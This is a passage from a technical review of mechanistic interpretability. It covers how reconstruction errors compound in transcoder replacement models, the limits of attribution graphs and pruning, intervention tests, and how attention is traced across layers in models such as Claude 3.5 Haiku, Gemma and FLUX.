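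### How fast the responses diverge in the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues measured a related kind of error growth. They made the same change in the original and in the local replacement model, which agree exactly until then, and compared the effects at each later layer. Let $\delta_l$ be the effect of the change on the original's stream, $d_l$ the difference between the two models' effects, and $\hat J_l$ the replaced layer's Jacobian. To first order,

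$$d_{l+1} = (I + \hat J_l)\,d_l + (\hat J_l - J_l)\,\delta_l$$

This has the same form as before, but the new error is the difference between how the replaced layer and the original layer respond. A dictionary can reconstruct every activation well and still respond wrongly to changes.

They perturbed single token positions in three ways: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and changing the strength of an earlier feature. They consider the third the most realistic, because random directions may lie in parts of the stream that the model hardly uses, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

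One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. For the largest dictionary, the cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change. With a cosine of 0.8, the normalised squared error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the length of the response. So if these averages are representative, nearly all of the error at this point comes from the response's direction, and its size is about right.

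Agreement in direction declines gradually over the following layers. The sizes can diverge drastically, more so with larger dictionaries, which also match direction slightly less well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the divergence in size. If a change makes the stream 10% longer, the original model divides by a number that is 10% larger, but the local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so its next MLP reads an input that is 10% too large. The same error can occur at each later layer.

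Errors grow slightly faster in the largest PLTs than in CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because a CLT feature writes directly to late layers, so its effect passes through fewer replaced steps.

The case studies were a coarser test, because they changed groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects. This may explain why steering usually had the predicted effects in them. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, and that predictions many layers after a change are much worse than those a few layers after it. These results also understate the problem in one respect, because they froze the attention patterns in both models, whereas in an ordinary run an error can also change where the heads attend.

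### Replacing many layers in other models

Replacing even one MLP can substantially raise a model's loss. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder that has 32 active features per token. The model's loss rose to what it had been after seeing only about a quarter of its training data. They expected that rewriting all the MLPs with natural-language descriptions of features would make the model completely unusable, so they limited the experiment to one.

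*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* shows how the loss of accuracy depends on the number of replaced layers in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. The dictionaries were trained on the original model's activations, but in the test each replaced layer passed its errors on to the next. The table gives the percent accuracy of a 12-layer version, with layers numbered 0 to 11 and the MLPs replaced at every token.

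| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, PLTs | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, PLTs | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 61.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 10–11 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| 7–11 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| 3–11 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| 0–11 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing the layers that the CLT reconstructs worst does not reduce accuracy the most. On CIFAR-100, the CLT explains about 86% of the variance around layers 7 to 9 and at least 96% in layer 0, yet replacing layers 7 to 11 leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy falls when the replacement starts earlier, which leaves more layers in which errors can grow.

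The classification depends only on the final vector of one summary token, though, so the test is less sensitive to errors in late layers. The last MLP's output at the image tokens, for example, has no effect on the classification. Replacing the MLPs only at the summary token left accuracy at the baseline even with all 12 layers replaced, probably because the summary token still receives information from image tokens that the original MLPs have processed.

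Better reconstruction usually helps a great deal. On ImageNet-100, replacing all layers with a CLT that explains 90% of the variance per layer lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. For a sister model with smaller image patches, a CLT that explains 95% lowered it by only 1.2 points. But average reconstruction quality doesn't determine the result, since another CLT for the first model also explains 90% and lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

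In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four denoising steps, each a full pass through 57 blocks. They replaced 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks with transcoders, one for image tokens and one for text tokens in each block, and left out the error terms. Over 512 prompts, the final latents (the compressed images before decoding) of the original and modified models had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. The pictures kept their composition and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This was not a full replacement, because the other 41 blocks were unchanged, but the errors had more opportunity to grow over four denoising steps than in a single pass.

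A check in the same paper gives a rough measurement of a gain. Mazur and colleagues built local replacement models, with errors added back and attention frozen, so that they differed from the original model only by rounding error. They used these models for one denoising step at a time. When they did this at the last step, the squared error in the final latent was $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$. At the first step, with three steps of the original model still to come, it was $2.5 \times 10^{-2}$. Each additional step made the squared error about six to eight times as large, so the error's length grew by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8 per step. The estimate is rough because the rounding errors may not have been equally large at every step. Still, the original model enlarged the errors with no dictionary involved.

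### What the errors are made of

Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the computation that their dictionaries miss "dark matter". Some of it is missed because even 30 million features are too few to cover every concept a model might know, so errors are larger on unusual text. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a misspelled prompt with random capitals that asked for malware to search for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

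An error that contains whole missing features should do more damage than random noise of the same length. Gemma 2 2B's stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random vector of length 1 typically changes the reading along any given direction by about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$. An error that consists of a missing feature lies along a direction that later blocks read, so it changes their reading by its full length. Missing features can also make errors add up in the worse of the two ways in the first table, because if ten layers amplify a feature that none of their dictionaries contains, all ten errors point in a similar direction.

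Some errors are also systematic. FLUX's activations change from one denoising step to the next, and Mazur and colleagues gave their transcoders the step number as an extra input. When they retrained some of them without it, the error in the text MLP of layer 6 roughly doubled, from 0.9% to 1.7%. In layer 12, the text transcoder needed 109 active features without the step number to reach the same error as it did with the step number and 23 features. Part of the error was therefore predictable from the step number, unlike random noise. For the image MLPs, the step number made little difference.

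Explanations add their own error, because a person's description of a feature is usually much coarser than the feature itself. Paulo and Belrose had a language model predict each feature's strength from its description, then ran Pythia with the predicted strengths. The loss was only slightly lower than with the MLP's output set to zero. Just 32 of their transcoder's 32,768 features are active at a time, so wrongly switching on 1% of the inactive ones would add over 300 false features. The language model wrongly switched on about 20%. Correcting the overall distribution of predicted strengths removed many of the false features, but also many of the correct ones.

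### Training against accumulated errors

Most transcoders are trained to reconstruct each MLP's output separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction from replacement, which is how closely the whole replacement model matches the original's predictions, and finds that the two can diverge. The recursion explains how, since later layers can nearly cancel a large error or amplify a small one until it completely changes the output, depending on the error's direction.

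End-to-end training therefore minimises the KL divergence between the two models' predictions instead of the error at each layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this when all the MLPs are replaced. With clean inputs, each encoder reads the original model's stream. With error-propagating inputs, it reads the replacement model's own stream, including errors from earlier layers. A dictionary that reproduced every MLP's computation exactly would score the same with either kind of input, or if it replaced only one MLP at a time. A gap between these scores therefore suggests that errors are compounding or that the dictionary works only on the states it was trained on.

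Training on the replacement model's own states addresses the problem most directly, since each dictionary learns to work with the inputs it will receive. But it can reward features that cancel an earlier dictionary's mistakes and correspond to nothing in the original model. Training only on the final output has a similar weakness because it doesn't constrain the states in between. This weakens the safeguard that Ameisen and colleagues hoped would keep a CLT close to the original model's steps.

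A compromise is to train on a loss that combines the reconstruction error at each layer with the KL divergence, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does for small corrections to its replacement layers. The layers with corrections had far lower reconstruction error than those without in every model and at every sparsity level. Adding a skip connection lowered the error further.

A skip connection is a matrix that maps the MLP's input straight to its output, next to the sparse features. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the transcoder computes

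$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

If part of what an MLP does is linear, such as adding 10% of its input back to the stream, sparse features are an inefficient way to represent it, because every direction in the input would need its own feature. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ can represent it without using any features. Paulo and Belrose report that adding this matrix improves the approximation without lowering interpretability scores. However, those scores rate only the features, and the part of the replacement model's computation that passes through $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ has no features to describe it.

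### What adding the errors back hides

Adding each reconstruction error back stops errors from accumulating, because every dictionary then receives the original model's stream. This makes $e_l$ zero at every layer, whatever the gains are.

The added errors are constants, so they stay the same when a researcher changes something. Suppose an MLP's output along some direction is proportional to a feature's strength and equals 4 when the feature has its normal strength. The dictionary predicts 3, and the error term supplies the missing 1.

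| Strength of the input feature | Original MLP writes | Dictionary predicts | With error added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Half | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The match is exact only in the first row. When the researcher ablates the feature, a quarter of the normal write remains in the local replacement model. Later layers read this leftover, which is one way the two models' responses diverge with depth.

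Reports of high fidelity therefore need to specify whether the test included error terms. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used PLTs to trace how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 40 layers manage an assistant's memory. They report that the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 97.3 to 98.7% of prompts, with a KL divergence below 0.003. The CLT for the 18-layer model matched on only 50%, although its test prompts were chosen to exclude easy predictions. Mao and colleagues don't say whether their test used error terms, but the replacement model they define for their circuits has them. Such a close match across 36 replaced layers would be surprising without them.

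Whether the test added the errors back affects one of their conclusions. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they found features that matter for deciding whether to update a memory, but none that matter for extracting facts or using them to answer. They cite the 98.7% match as evidence that poor dictionaries don't explain the missing features. If the test added the errors back, a poor dictionary would have matched just as well, and the missing features could be in the error terms.

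## Attribution errors along long paths

Adding the reconstruction errors back makes every activation in the local replacement model match the original on the traced prompt. Attributions can still identify the wrong causes, because they rely on slopes at that one state, and a slope describes only the effect of small changes. Features switch on and off, so removing a cause can have a very different effect from weakening it slightly, and the resulting attribution errors compound over many steps.

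### Gradients and thresholds

Gradient methods such as edge attribution patching spare researchers from testing links one by one. Even GPT-2 small has about 10,000 links between its attention heads, MLPs and residual stream, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). If a cause has strength $a'$ on a corrupted prompt and $a$ on the normal one, its estimated effect on an output measure $M$ is

$$(a - a')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

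The estimate is exact if $M$ changes linearly between the two values, but a feature with a threshold doesn't change linearly. Suppose a feature's strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, where $a$ is the strength of its cause, and $a$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the normal one. Restoring the cause raises the feature from 0 to 2. On the corrupted prompt, the cause is below the threshold, so the slope is 0 and the estimated effect is 0. On the normal prompt, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 3, which is 50% too high.

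The chain rule multiplies the slopes along a path, so one flat step in a path of seven makes the whole path's attribution zero. Smaller errors also compound. If each step's estimate is 20% too high, the product after seven steps is 3.6 times too large. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that flat responses often produce broken circuits that lack important intermediate nodes.

The output measure can be flat too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced edge attribution patching, warns against using the KL divergence from the normal output as the measure. This divergence is never negative and is zero for the unchanged model, so it is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero.

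### Integrated gradients and relevance rules

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an average along a path between the two prompts. As *EAP-GP* (2025) explains, researchers usually approximate the average with a sum over $k$ points:

$$(a-a')\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{j}{k}(x-x')}$$

Here $x'$ and $x$ are the token embeddings of the corrupted and the normal prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined this idea with edge attribution patching. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average slope is 2/3 and the credit is 2, which is correct. The method needs a forward and a backward pass for each point.

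Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a score backwards from the output and divides it among each unit's inputs according to fixed rules. A common rule for a nonlinear function replaces its slope with the ratio of output to input. On the normal prompt in the example, the ratio is 2/3, so this rule also gives a credit of 2. The table shows the result of each method for the same change in the cause, from 0 to 3, with three kinds of response.

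| | Ramp: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ | Jump: JumpReLU with threshold 1 | Saturation: $\min(a, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient on the corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient on the normal prompt | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ratio rule on the normal prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Integrated gradients fail for the jump feature, which matters because many transcoders use JumpReLU. The feature's strength jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the slopes on either side don't include that jump. The ratio rule is right in all three columns only because the cause and the feature both start at 0. If the cause had strength 2 on the corrupted prompt, the ramp feature would rise by 1, but the ratio rule would assign a credit of 0.67. The rule also assigns no credit when the feature is off at the point of evaluation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) evaluates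 its relevance scores on the corrupted prompt, so this problem could affect them.

Relevance rules can bring attributions for a model's own MLPs much closer to the results of patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces gradients with LRP coefficients and compares both methods with actual patching on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for the relevance rules. The relevance rules need no more model runs than gradients do.

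The advantage nearly disappears for the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Chen and colleagues adapted the relevance rules to CLTs and compared them with their gradient ranking on the IOI task. With 50 features, the KL divergence from the original model in Gemma 2 2B was 0.86 for the relevance rules and 0.91 for gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was 1.32 and 1.33, respectively. With 200 features, gradients were slightly better in both models. These differences are all much smaller than the variation between prompts. This may be because an active transcoder feature passes on its input unchanged, so its slope and ratio are the same, as in the jump column.

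### Features near or below their threshold

An attribution graph divides each active feature's input exactly among its sources, but the edge weights don't give the effect of removing a source. Suppose a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 receives 0.6 from each of two sources. Each edge has a weight of 0.6, half of the feature's activation of 1.2. Removing either source leaves an input of 0.6, below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0.

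Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, even if something in the computation switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A graph for a correct answer about Michael Jordan leaves out this suppression. They found it by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were active in at least one of them. This requires a good guess about what to compare, because the dictionary contains tens of millions of inactive features. The researchers suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate, which would find some of the missing causes without guessing what to compare.

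### Broken chains and error nodes

A path also breaks if the dictionaries lack one of its features. If each step's feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ steps is intact with probability $p^n$. With 95% coverage ($p = 0.95$), this probability is 0.70 for seven steps, as in the earlier example, and 0.21 for 30. A 30-step chain would need about 99.65% coverage to be intact with probability 0.9.

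Coverage is probably not independent across layers, since a concept too rare for one layer's dictionary is likely to be missing from neighbouring layers' dictionaries too. Failures would then cluster on unusual topics, and tracing would work better on common topics than the formula suggests. A graph can also contain several routes from the same token, so one missing feature doesn't always disconnect the token.

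When the dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's contribution goes into an error node, where a backward trace ends. For example, with the garbled malware request that Haiku refused, tracing back from the refusal features active at the start of the reply leads to error nodes on the garbled words. Prompts designed to get around a model's training are often as unlike ordinary text as this one, so dictionaries may be weakest on some of the behaviour that people most want to explain. Changing the garbled words one at a time and rerunning the model could still show which of them trigger the refusal, but not the steps in between.

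### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features. Both use the normalised matrix of absolute edge weights, $A$, and the influence along all paths, $B$. Zhuo and colleagues give exact definitions for an output node $t$:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

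In the second formula, $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, and the output node has a weight of 1. The completeness score averages the quality of individual steps, weighting more important nodes more heavily, whereas the replacement score counts only whole paths without errors.

Longer paths lower the replacement score but not the completeness score. In a simple chain of $n$ steps where every node gets a share $f$ of its input from the previous node and the rest from errors, completeness is $f$ and replacement is $f^n$. The last column of the table shows the log of the replacement score divided by the log of the completeness score, which is the length of the simple chain that would produce both scores.

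| Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness | Equivalent chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt: CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 18-layer model, one prompt: per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 prompts: Cross-Layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 prompts: CLT with a fixed number of features per layer | 0.577 | 0.894 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 prompts: JumpReLU CLT | 0.589 | 0.897 | 4.9 |

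The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues, for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone". The equivalent lengths for this prompt are close to the average path lengths they measured on the capital-city analogy, 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The CLT's much higher replacement score on this prompt therefore seems to come almost entirely from its shorter paths, since its single steps are hardly more complete than those of the PLTs.

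The other rows come from Zhuo and colleagues and compare three kinds of CLT, with no PLTs. Cross-Layer TopK, which divides a fixed total of 360 active features among the layers in any proportion, has the best scores, but the margins are small. The JumpReLU version has the second-best replacement score even though it reconstructs the MLP outputs worst, leaving 32% of the variance unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which give influence more routes through the graph. A high score can therefore come from more active features as well as from better ones.

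### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes nodes with little influence, but it often lowers a graph's completeness considerably. For the acronym prompt mentioned earlier, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, with the deleted nodes counted as errors. A stricter threshold of 70% left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

Pruning is most likely to discard influence that is spread thinly across many nodes. Suppose 50 nodes share 80% of the influence and another 1,000 have 0.02% each. The default threshold of 80% removes all 1,000, although together they account for a fifth of the total. This may not matter much for understanding the output if those nodes do unrelated things, but if they all represent one idea, pruning removes a major cause of the output.

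Large dictionaries make the second case more likely because they divide general ideas into narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew.

Pruning can also remove features that matter mainly in combination. In Llama 3.2 1B, the layer 0 feature for words beginning with "J" fell just below Chen and colleagues' cutoff. Their pairwise test kept it because it and a layer 5 feature for given names restored more of the model's behaviour together than separately. They attribute this to the spelling cue in layer 0 strengthening the name feature five layers later. On the IOI task, 50 features chosen with this test did about as well as 75 chosen by gradients alone.

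### Absolute values and cancellation

Influence scores use absolute values, so they can give credit to a node that has no net effect. Suppose a source S activates two features, one that adds 1 to a target's input and one that subtracts 1. A separate token adds 2. The absolute weights are 1, 1 and 2, so S and the token each get an influence of 0.5. Yet removing S would leave the target's input unchanged, while removing the token would switch the target off.

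Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. In the example, this reduces S's influence to 1/3, which is still too high, and it hides inhibition completely. Keeping the signs and dividing by the net input would give S the correct value of zero, but weights could then grow very large along long paths. If a feature receives 10 and −9, its net input is 1 and the signed shares are 10 and −9. A path that follows the positive share through seven such steps would have a weight of ten million.

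### Testing a graph by intervention

Because attributions can be wrong in these ways, researchers check them by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues do this with constrained patching, described earlier, and keep the attention patterns fixed.

Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A in layer 2 activates B in layer 6, which activates C in layer 10, which raises the probability of a word. A researcher suppresses A and holds the MLPs of layers 2 to 5 at their changed outputs. B's input then changes as predicted almost automatically, because the graph's edge from A to B is a product of the same fixed vectors and matrices. The changes in C and the word's probability are the real test, because the original MLPs from layer 6 onwards produce them. If the researcher held the MLPs of layers 2 to 12 instead, those of layers 6 and 10 couldn't respond, and the test would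 miss the effects on C and the word.

A variant called iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes the knock-on effects there. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features, so errors can cascade. The recomputed effects also come from the dictionary instead of the original MLPs.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also found direct edges easy to confirm. It tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph by adding a small push along the source feature's direction. The target moved in the predicted direction about 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. These edges are first-order estimates, so close agreement is expected for a small push.

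Ameisen and colleagues ran a harder test on their graph for 36 + 59. They reversed the features for a number ending in 6, which suppressed both the "6 + 9" features and the features for sums ending in 5. The features for the sum's approximate size hardly changed. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The interventions support the claim that separate routes compute the size and the last digit, but they don't confirm the details of the arithmetic.

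The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects comes from a broader check by the same researchers. For each ablated feature in layer $i$, they held the MLPs of layers $i$ to $i+2$ fixed and measured how much every later feature changed relative to its original strength. A correlation of 0.72 means influence accounts for about half the variance in the rankings. Few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or a large effect and no influence. The comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph distinguishes support from inhibition. It also combines near and distant targets, so it doesn't show how much the predictions worsen with distance.

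Mazur and colleagues repeated the test with per-layer transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell and described the agreement as comparable. Features with the same predicted influence still had widely different measured effects. Predicted influence varied over about two orders of magnitude, and measured effects over at least three.

A feature's high rank in the graph doesn't show what it contributes to an answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT. They gave the model prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressed features of one state and amplified those of another, and checked whether the answer changed to the second state's capital. Unlike in the tests above, the attention patterns could change. They grouped features by the concepts the features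 respond to on a few related prompts. Swapping these groups redirected the answer for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Swapping the features with the most graph influence, up to the same total influence, redirected it for 4.2%, and swapping random features redirected it for 0.7%.

The influential features may still be important. Many of them probably represent things that all the prompts share, such as the request for a capital, so exchanging them between two states would leave the answer the same. The replacement score wasn't a good guide to the effect of an intervention either. For the Dallas prompt, a hand-made selection of 21 features has a replacement score of 0.30, and the automatic method's 458 features have 0.53. Yet the hand-made groups changed the prediction to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states, and the automatic groups did so for 40.

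## Attention in chains that span many layers

Attribution graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) take the attention patterns recorded on the prompt as given. An edge between features at two positions therefore shows what information moved, but not which heads moved it or why they attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

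### Two graphs without the interesting step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for the token "Sally" connect directly to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the output. This shows that the model said "Sally" because the word occurs earlier in the text, but not why it chose "Sally" over other earlier words, such as "visiting". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this choice in small attention-only models, where one head marks each token with the token before it and an induction head looks for the token marked with "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could be seen as a step backwards on this prompt.

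Their other case is a multiple-choice question that asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers 1776 as A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" and to a feature active on the tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. By searching manually, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They could only guess how the features lead the model to the letter. The model might also attach the same internal tag to "B" and "1945" and use the tag to find the letter directly.

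### How heads in different layers combine

A head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can influence it through any of the three. The induction circuit uses keys, because the earlier head writes to the position that the induction head attends to. An earlier head can also change what a later head looks for. In a code model from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for example, one head writes the nesting depth of the brackets and a later head reads it through its query. In composition through values, a later head passes on content that an earlier head brought to a position. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns include composition through values but miss composition through queries and keys.

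Models can chain many such reads. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) studies the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a LoRA, a small trained addition to its weights. The model is given interleaved chains of lines and has to follow one chain back from each line to its parent. Removing the ten heads that read parent lines lowered accuracy at a distance of 16 lines from 89% to 53%, whereas removing ten random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 83%. The model depends on these heads, but the ablation doesn't show which features they matched at each step.

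To find those features, a researcher can take apart the attention score, which is the number a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax. Leaving aside a constant scale, the score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. If a dictionary describes each of the two vectors as a sum of features, the product becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} z_f^{(i)} z_g^{(j)}\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

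Here $f$ runs over the features active at the query position and $g$ over those at the key position. With 88 active features per token, as in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, a single attention score in one head has up to $88^2 = 7{,}744$ feature pairs.

The number of features to explain can multiply with each attention step in a chain. Explaining one step means explaining the feature that the head moved and the query and key features that made it attend there, and each of these may come from an earlier head. If a researcher keeps one moved feature and the five strongest query-key pairs at every step, there are up to 11 features to explain after one step, $11^3 = 1{,}331$ after three and 161,051 after five. The real numbers would be smaller because the same features recur, but a long chain still needs drastic pruning.

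### Attention superposition

Single heads may also be the wrong units. In attention superposition, several heads jointly perform one operation, and each also takes part in unrelated ones. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.6 to "Sally" and 0.4 to a comma, and another gives 0.6 to "Sally" and 0.4 to "visiting". If both write along the same direction, that direction receives 1.2 from "Sally" and 0.4 from each of the other tokens. A later neuron with a threshold of 0.5 responds only to "Sally", although each head also attends to another token. An explanation of either head's pattern would include reasons for attending to the comma or to "visiting" that are irrelevant to the result.

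*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that this happens in language models. An earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. Other researchers found dictionary features of attention outputs to which several heads contribute, and in a constructed example, two heads carry out five attention operations. When He and colleagues trained their own decomposition, about 25% of its units corresponded to more than one of the model's heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in reasoning tasks, where many heads each take part in several sub-tasks, such as matching a rule's condition and selecting a premise.

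Much less is known about heads in different layers that jointly perform one operation. He and colleagues say their method can't detect this because it decomposes one attention layer at a time. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give indirect evidence in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They had to change what about 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads read before the model stopped completing "Aunt" with "Sally", but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head attends to "Sally" once an earlier one has stopped doing so. Such a backup route across layers would be related to cross-layer superposition but wouldn't prove it.

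### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues use the term "QK attribution" for splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The table gives an invented example for a head at the second "Aunt". Each entry is one feature pair's contribution to the head's attention score for "Sally".

| | Key: first name | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: a name comes next | 2 | 0 |
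| Query: an aunt's name comes next | 0 | 3 |

The total score is 5. Suppose the text also mentions a friend called Bob, whose position has only the first-name feature and so scores 2, and that no other position matters. After the softmax, the head gives "Sally" a weight of $e^5/(e^5+e^2) \approx 0.95$. Removing the aunt feature from the key at "Sally" lowers this to 0.5. But the weight would also fall to 0.5 if Bob's score rose to 5 and nothing at "Sally" changed. Scores at one position therefore can't fully explain where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues compute both positive and negative attributions for every position, but still have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

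A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. The backward pass that computes an edge doesn't divide its strength among the heads, and even with a CLT there are far too many routes through chains of heads to list. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by putting features at every layer. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and connect only features in adjacent layers, so that information can pass through at most one head along any edge. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ is then

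$$z_s\, z_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s\big)\, a_{ij}^h$$

where $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight. They call this a head loading. Head loadings identify the heads that matter for an edge, and QK attributions explain where those heads attended.

This choice loses much of the benefit of a CLT. A feature that persists through 20 layers becomes 20 nodes again, and the edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being traced. Kamath and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because the alternatives they tried, which put dictionaries on attention outputs or replaced the attention layers, accumulated errors across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

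### Circuits that became visible in Haiku

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the trace goes through two attention steps. At the first "Sally", heads whose queries contain "first name" features attend to keys with features for a title before a name, and copy over the fact that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", the queries of other heads match names in general and, separately, names of aunts and uncles. These heads attend to "Sally" and copy it into the prediction. This resembles the classic induction circuit, but the match depends partly on meaning instead of an identical token.

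To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", but only for the heads that carried the edge. The model then predicted generic names for aunts. The features stayed in the stream for every other purpose, so this is good evidence that the heads use them to decide where to attend. The features don't explain the effect of word order. If a text named two aunts, the model would presumably prefer the more recent one. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which build position into the attention calculation and not into the stream, so in those models a list of stream features can't explain that preference.

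For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry "B" to the answer have keys that match the "correct answer" features. They tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when features at the last position indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Moving the "correct answer" features from option B to another option changed the model's answer. This explains the step missing from the earlier graph, but not the comparison that makes 1945 the right answer. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide how information passes between those tokens.

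Tracing attention can also show that a chain is shorter than expected. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" if the two fit together, and another set attends if they don't. They found no clear sign that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both sets moved attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "No". The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

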